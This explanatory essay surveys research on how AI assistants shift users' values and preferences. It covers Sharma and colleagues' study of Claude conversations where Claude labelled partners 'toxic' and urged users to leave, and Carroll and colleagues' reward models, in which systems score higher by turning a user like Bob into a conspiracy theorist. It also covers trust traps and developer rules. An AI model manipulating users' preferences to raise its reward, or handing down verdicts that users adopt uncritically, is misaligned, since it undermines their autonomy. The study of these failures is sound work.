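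Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for cases in which users handed their value judgments over to it. Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 2,100 conversations were severe cases and about 1 in 70 were mild. In one severe pattern, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave. Users in the more serious cases nearly always asked for Claude's verdicts themselves and rarely disagreed with them.

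The researchers found no conversation in the sample where a user had demonstrably made a judgment at odds with their own values. They warn against taking this as good news, because their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. The method would miss someone who adopted Claude's opinion of her husband and never questioned it.

### Applying the test

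Under Ammann's test, the case of Rahman's participants is far from Elsa's because the chat left their ability to change course largely intact. Nobody coerced them or exploited a weakness. They typed what they liked, wrote their own advice and were back near their starting point one task later.

The participants' case is also quite different from Daniel's, and is closest to Finley's. Daniel wanted to come to love jazz, but no participant had set out to care more about success, and the researchers had not told participants that the study measured changes in values. Three chatbots from different companies moved people in the same direction, which suggests that the direction did not come from the participants' own aims.

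It remains unclear whether a person can redirect a change that she doesn't notice. Nobody prevents her from stopping, but nothing prompts her to. In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) argue that repeated use of chatbots can gradually change how people think and act, and that people are unlikely to notice. Their paper is a framework for research and offers no new data, but its remedies fit Ammann's test well. They suggest asking the chatbot for the strongest counterargument and setting a minimum delay before any high-stakes decision. A delay would be especially useful against a temporary shift like the one Rahman and colleagues measured. A person who resigned from her job during the chat would have to live with the result after the shift had faded, but if she waited until the next day,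 she could decide with her usual priorities.

Philosophers disagree about whether an unnoticed shift in values is a problem when nobody intended it. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026), in *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, hold that it is, because it can alienate people from their own identity. They are answering criticism from Aboodi (2025), who argued that such shifts are a problem only when they result from manipulation, and that the worry about authenticity is peculiar to Western cultures. If Aboodi is right, the thinking-partner chats are probably unobjectionable. They could still be a concern under Ammann's test, which does not require a manipulator.

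The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied show a different gap in the test. The users directed the conversation, asked for the verdicts and could have stopped at any time. But a person who asks a chatbot what to think of her marriage and accepts the answer has let it decide her conclusion, even though she chose to consult it, just as Elsa may have chosen to go to her first meeting. Applying the test here requires knowing whether the user weighed the answer for herself, which a transcript seldom shows.

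### Hard cases

Another reader of Ammann's posts suggested that some changes are acceptable even though nobody could stop them midway, and compared them to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to halt. A person might endorse such a change beforehand, and would still endorse it with full knowledge and time to reflect. Ammann saw the appeal of this, but she was wary of relying on what a fully informed self would want, because there may be several such selves with different wishes, and nobody knows what they would accept. She conceded that her test has "limited ambition" and would sometimes rule out good changes. For example, it would rule out pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people could back out. She still prefers the test because she thinks giving it up would risk much worse outcomes.

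Her answer is more convincing for the button, where the people affected never chose anything, than for the bridge. A man who checks himself into a locked clinic for a month to overcome an addiction can't stop halfway, but he chose that constraint knowing what it was for, so he arguably directed the change.

Medication is a harder case. Antidepressants can change what a person wants by acting directly on the brain, and most people find this acceptable if the patient takes them voluntarily. But suppose a rare, unforeseen side effect changes a patient's personality. She agreed to take the drug, but not to that change. Ammann accepts that self-direction does not settle everything, and she planned to test her account on parenting and education. Children can't choose or halt most of their upbringing, yet few people would call all of it illegitimate. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*,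 go beyond self-direction and want AI systems to support changes that people endorse on reflection and that have a sound basis in knowledge. Those conditions would help with the patient's case, but they again raise the problem of deciding whose reflection counts.

Where people's existing values came from also matters. One reader remarked that employers seem partly responsible for how highly many people value their careers. Ammann agreed that nobody can step outside the ideology they live in, and hoped only for processes that help people push against it. Earlier influences had also shaped the priorities that Rahman's participants returned to, and not all of those influences would pass her test.

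### Changes that AI could prevent

An AI system could also do wrong by preventing people from changing. Ammann argues that most people would consider a society authoritarian if it stopped its members from exploring new interests. Someone who did not know what place she would have in society would want everyone to be free to explore new interests.

She uses the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value collapse" to explain how AI might take it away without anyone intending to. In value collapse, an explicit measure of a value crowds out the value itself. For example, a student who loves learning might attend a school that reports her progress as a grade average. Because people notice what they care about, the average draws her attention to whatever raises it. She drops a course she was only curious about, so she has fewer chances to discover what the average leaves out, such as wisdom or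 a sense of civic duty, and less reason to doubt the measure.

Ammann expects AI to strengthen this effect, because it pursues explicit criteria more effectively and in more areas of life. In her main example, a company scores job applicants on their degrees and years of experience. An employee reading the applications might come across a self-taught candidate with a remarkable project, realise the company needs people like that, and propose new criteria. Software that applied the old criteria consistently would reject the candidate, and the company would not learn that it needs such people. An assistant that suggested hobbies to fit a person's known tastes could have the same effect in private life.

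She does not want to abolish measures, since grades let people compare work in mathematics with work in history. She also does not think value collapse is inevitable. A company could have people read a random sample of the applications its software rejects, which would restore some of the chances to learn.

Ammann describes a plausible mechanism but does not measure its strength. Rahman and colleagues found one effect consistent with it. After participants chatted with ChatGPT, the range of ideas in their advice narrowed relative to the group that had read the fixed text. The changes for Claude and Gemini were smaller and not statistically significant, and all the changes had disappeared by the next task. Because the chatbots were not applying an explicit measure of anyone's values, this is at most indirect evidence for value collapse.

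## If preferences change, which ones should an AI system serve?

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget those instructions and order her some fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues use this example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) to ask which of a person's preferences an AI system should serve. Respecting Alice's choices does not settle the question, because she made both requests freely.

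The example becomes harder if the assistant can influence Alice. Suppose a company trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, though the Alice who gave the first instruction might have been horrified.

The question of which preferences to serve when they change is older than AI assistants. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, describes it in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021). People usually make decisions by consulting their values. For example, a man deciding whether to carry an umbrella considers how likely rain is and how much he minds getting wet. But becoming a parent is what L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, and a person's values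 before and after it may support opposite choices.

Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for all of them. The present self owes some weight to future selves, who will live with the decision, and perhaps to past selves who made sacrifices for the present one. He does not say how much weight each should get. On this view, Alice's assistant should consider both requests, but it still has to decide which to follow. Pettigrew's account is also about people choosing for themselves, whereas an AI system that gives weight to a person's future selves might be able to produce selves that are easy to please.

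### A model of a person who can change

To study the problem, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. In that model, a system takes an action in some situation, which leads to a new situation and earns a reward. Their version, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process or DR-MDP, has five parts:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of possible situations, and A is the set of actions the system can take. Θ is the set of the person's possible states of mind. A state of mind θ includes anything that affects her judgments, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. T gives the probability of each next situation and next state of mind, given the present ones and the system's action. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person, in state of mind θ, gives to action a when it leads from situation s to situation s′.

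The system can change a person's preferences, so she can score the same action differently at different times. To train a system, engineers add up the scores over many steps, so they must choose which version of her preferences (θ) to use at each step. The DR-MDP does not specify which one to use.

Carroll and colleagues argue that an engineer can't avoid the choice by treating Alice's state of mind as part of the situation and using one reward function that depends on it. This either means scoring each moment by her state of mind at that moment, which is itself a choice, or leaves open which preferences to serve. They also doubt that engineers could discover a "true" set of preferences beneath the changing ones. That would take either a nearly perfect account of how biases distort people's feedback, or feedback from people in an ideal state of knowledge and calm that nobody reaches.

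### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob scores an exposure at −100, while Bob the conspiracy theorist scores it at +100. If each step counts as Bob judges it at the time, constant exposure over H steps earns

−100 + 100(H − 1)

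This comes to 0 after two steps and 100 after three. Doing nothing earns less than 100 over three steps; it would earn 30 at 10 points a step, the figure in a parallel example from the same paper. So turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist scores best from the third step on. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning are scored in roughly this way, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment.

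Someone might defend the result by arguing that Bob's later enjoyment outweighs his first objection. This argument assumes that the two Bobs' scores are on the same scale. If ordinary Bob knew how the system added up the scores, he could exaggerate his dislike to protect himself, and the other Bob could exaggerate in return.

In another example from the paper, the system's choice is harder to defend. A person in her original state of mind gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Once influenced, she gives 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, but influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system influences her even though both versions of her would rather be left alone, because the influenced one gives higher scores to everything.

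### Scoring by the preferences a person starts with

One remedy is to score every step by the person's initial preferences, so that the system gains nothing by changing how they judge things later. This protects Bob if he starts as his ordinary self. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring begins, the system scores highest by continuing to show him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest, the system would score higher by drawing him back in. This problem is called lock-in, where the system keeps a person at present or past preferences when he might have good reason to change.

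It may not help for a company to ask Bob for his preferences again every few months, because he will keep asking for conspiracy theories as long as the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist. A therapy chatbot could do similar harm by learning a client's preferences at the first session and then encouraging the unhealthy thoughts he endorsed that day, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

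Scoring an AI system's actions by a person's initial preferences can also lead the system to push the person away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it. By his initial preferences, the best thing the assistant can do is still to make him a poet and keep him one, even though he will then score each step at −10.

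### Why changing the horizon is not enough

A system that plans only a few steps ahead can't learn forms of influence that take longer, and it has less time to make up for any reward lost while influencing the person. Showing Bob conspiracy theories, for example, does not increase total reward over one step. Carroll and colleagues also study a simple class of DR-MDPs in which the person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. They prove that if the long-run average reward is higher after influence than it could be without it, influence is always the best policy when the horizon is long enough.

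But a system with a short horizon can overlook the later harm from its influence. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less later, so a short-horizon system will choose it while one that plans further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A longer horizon may also make other kinds of influence worthwhile for the system, such as encouraging addiction.

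Some influence scores higher than leaving the person alone only at intermediate horizons. In one of the paper's examples, influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points in the third and one point less in each step after that. Leaving the person alone earns 1 point a step. Influence has the higher total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so an engineer who tested only 5 steps and 20 steps would miss the incentive to influence.

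It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. A recommender that chooses one video at a time looks myopic, but it may choose each video for its predicted effect on how long the user will watch that day. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the company keeps retraining the predictor on new data and the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as one trained for the long term.

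### Eight answers compared

Moment-by-moment scoring and initial preferences are two of eight objectives that the paper compares.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Reason for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step, as she is then | She is the one living through that moment | Rewards turning her into someone who gives higher scores |
| Final | The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Rewards any influence that leaves her approving |
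| Initial | The person at the start | Changing her later judgments earns nothing | Can lock her in, or push her away from what she wanted and make her miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person she would have been at each step without the system | Allows for ordinary change | Gives up on improving on the natural course, and would still make Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, if her preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system | Rules out influence | Blocks welcome changes and often leaves the system nothing to do |
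| Myopic | The person now, for the next step only | The system can't plan to profit from changing her | Still favours clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | One state of mind that the designers choose | Some judgments are more trustworthy than others | Designers must decide which, and the system can still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of herself she could become | No version should lose out because the system exists | Often permits only inaction |

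The final objective offers the least protection. It would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist even in a single step, because it counts only the preferences he ends up with. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, in which people judge a reply after reading it. Williams and colleagues' thumbs-up experiment later showed how this can go wrong.

The natural-shifts objective resembles one of the two baselines in the 2022 penalty. It fails for Derek because, without the assistant, he would have kept dreaming of poetry, so his natural preferences still favour making him a poet.

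ParetoUD is the authors' own proposal, and it allows influence if every version of the person accepts the result. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". If EU_θ(π) is the total score that the person in state of mind θ would expect to give to policy π, the rule requires

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ in Θ

Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both prefer either career to staying stuck. The assistant may therefore encourage Taylor to pursue either.

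Few cases are this convenient. Ordinary Bob objects to any exposure, so the system must do nothing, and the same goes for Derek. The rule also gives a veto to selves that only the system could create. Bob the conspiracy theorist could block a good news service that would annoy him, even though he would exist only if the system had first shown Bob conspiracy theories.

### What the scores leave out

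In the paper's parallel example, Diana is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through bad news, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she scores them at 100 and −100. ParetoUD would leave her on the couch. Many people would think the nudge was fine, or even the whole point of having a trainer.

In the model, Diana's case is mathematically the same as Bob's, so no objective that uses only the scores can nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. This is the paper's most important argument because it applies to any formula of this kind, not just the eight. To tell the cases apart, a system needs information that the scores leave out. One candidate is how the change happens, which Ammann's test relies on. Diana can ignore a nudge or switch the trainer off, but the example doesn't include enough detail to tell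 whether Bob keeps that kind of control.

The examples are deliberately simple, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't measure how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows every version of the person and how she moves between them. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the problem remains even with perfect knowledge. The assumption that the system can "do nothing" is a bigger problem. A feed has to show something, so in the clickbait example they chose ordinary news as the default, which they call somewhat arbitrary. A different default would change both what counts as influence and what ParetoUD allows.

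The model also can't directly represent a person's preferences about how her own preferences change. Alice may want to be free to change her mind about food but not want her assistant to talk her into it. In the model, she can score the meals and the conversations, but not the change in her preferences.

### Conditions on how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran build such preferences into their proposal. They still want a system to improve people's well-being, as far as it can estimate this, but only in ways that meet five conditions:

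- A person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values should not come into lasting conflict.
- She should endorse the overall course of events when she looks back on it.
- The system should change her preferences only by a limited amount and at a limited speed.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

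To limit influence, they compare the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at step t, a policy must satisfy

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

The advantage of this limit over the 2022 penalty is that a system can't outweigh it by earning extra engagement. But the formula compares averages, which can conceal large shifts. A system equally likely to push a person far to the left or far to the right could leave her expected position unchanged and pass.

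Alice's case shows how the conditions depend on one another. She is satisfied looking back, so the change in her preferences meets the second condition, which has the same weakness as the final objective. If the assistant soothed her by suggesting that fast food is harmless, it violated the condition on beliefs. If she knows the risks and has come to care less about them, the main protection left is the limit on influence, which depends on the baseline.

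So the proposal still faces the earlier dilemma. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline varies with the setting, and might be minimal intervention in one case and a human tutor in another. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where a person's existing course involves addiction or violence. Alice's assistant could press her quite hard to eat well if the baseline is a human doctor, but the same pressure might exceed the limit if the baseline is no assistant. They acknowledge that these choices are value judgments, and they don't specify how large the limits should be. They add to the eight objectives a way to state limits on the change itself, though they have not tested it.

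### An assistant with an outdated picture

A system can also influence people by acting on preferences they no longer hold. An assistant that learned a woman's priorities during her ten years in sales might keep planning her weeks around her career after she has a child and wants something else. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) models this with simulated people who each have a personal assistant.

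Each person has values V, and the assistant has a picture of them, M. A third quantity, E, stands for the values that would suit present conditions best, and it moves as society changes. At each step, people move towards E as they learn from experience, but the assistant pulls them back towards M with strength α. The assistant updates M at a rate λ, so a low λ means that its picture is old. In a simplified version with one person and steady social change, she trails behind E by a fixed distance. The assistant multiplies that distance by

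1 + α/λ

In the paper's default settings, α and λ are both 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. If the assistant learned five times more slowly, the lag would be six times as large as without the assistant.

A person may not notice that her assistant is holding her back. In the model, she relies on the assistant as long as its picture of her resembles her. A stronger pull from the assistant does not widen the gap between her and that picture, because it holds her back too. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". After a sudden and extreme social change in one simulation, people whose assistants had a weak pull on them recovered quickly, while those whose assistants had a strong pull stayed badly adapted and kept using them heavily.

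The authors point out that a system that learns only from a person's past gives all the weight to her past selves and none to her future ones, contrary to Pettigrew's advice. They propose that the assistant weaken its pull and learn faster when its user's values diverge from E. But that requires the assistant to know E, or a good substitute for it, and so to know which values she ought to have. The model also assumes that society is moving in the right direction. The authors acknowledge that if public opinion were turning against human rights, an assistant that held people to their older values might do some good. These results all come from equations and simulations, and α would be hard to measure in real users.

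### Developers' written rules

Companies have to decide how their assistants should behave before this problem is solved, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents that set this out. Tomašev and colleagues describe these documents as combining broad objectives, prohibitions and ways to resolve conflicts with traits such as honesty and care.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules, which it reserves mainly for cases where mistakes would have severe consequences, where judgment may be unreliable, or where a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. For Alice, a simple strict rule would be to always follow her latest request. That would let her change her mind, but it would make her first instruction useless. A model that uses judgment could try to work out whether she has reconsidered or is just hungry. Anthropic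 accepts that such a model's behaviour is harder to predict and check.

This approach is closest to the privileged objective among the eight, because the developer supplies a standard that does not come from any version of the user. The match is loose, since Anthropic says it does not have a fixed set of correct values in mind. Written rules can also forbid a method such as deception whatever the person thinks of the result, which none of the eight objectives can do. Such a rule has more in common with Ammann's test.

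A shared standard also has a drawback. When Tomašev and colleagues added developer-written values to their model, these values pulled everyone towards the same point, and communities became more alike even when their members had little influence on one another.
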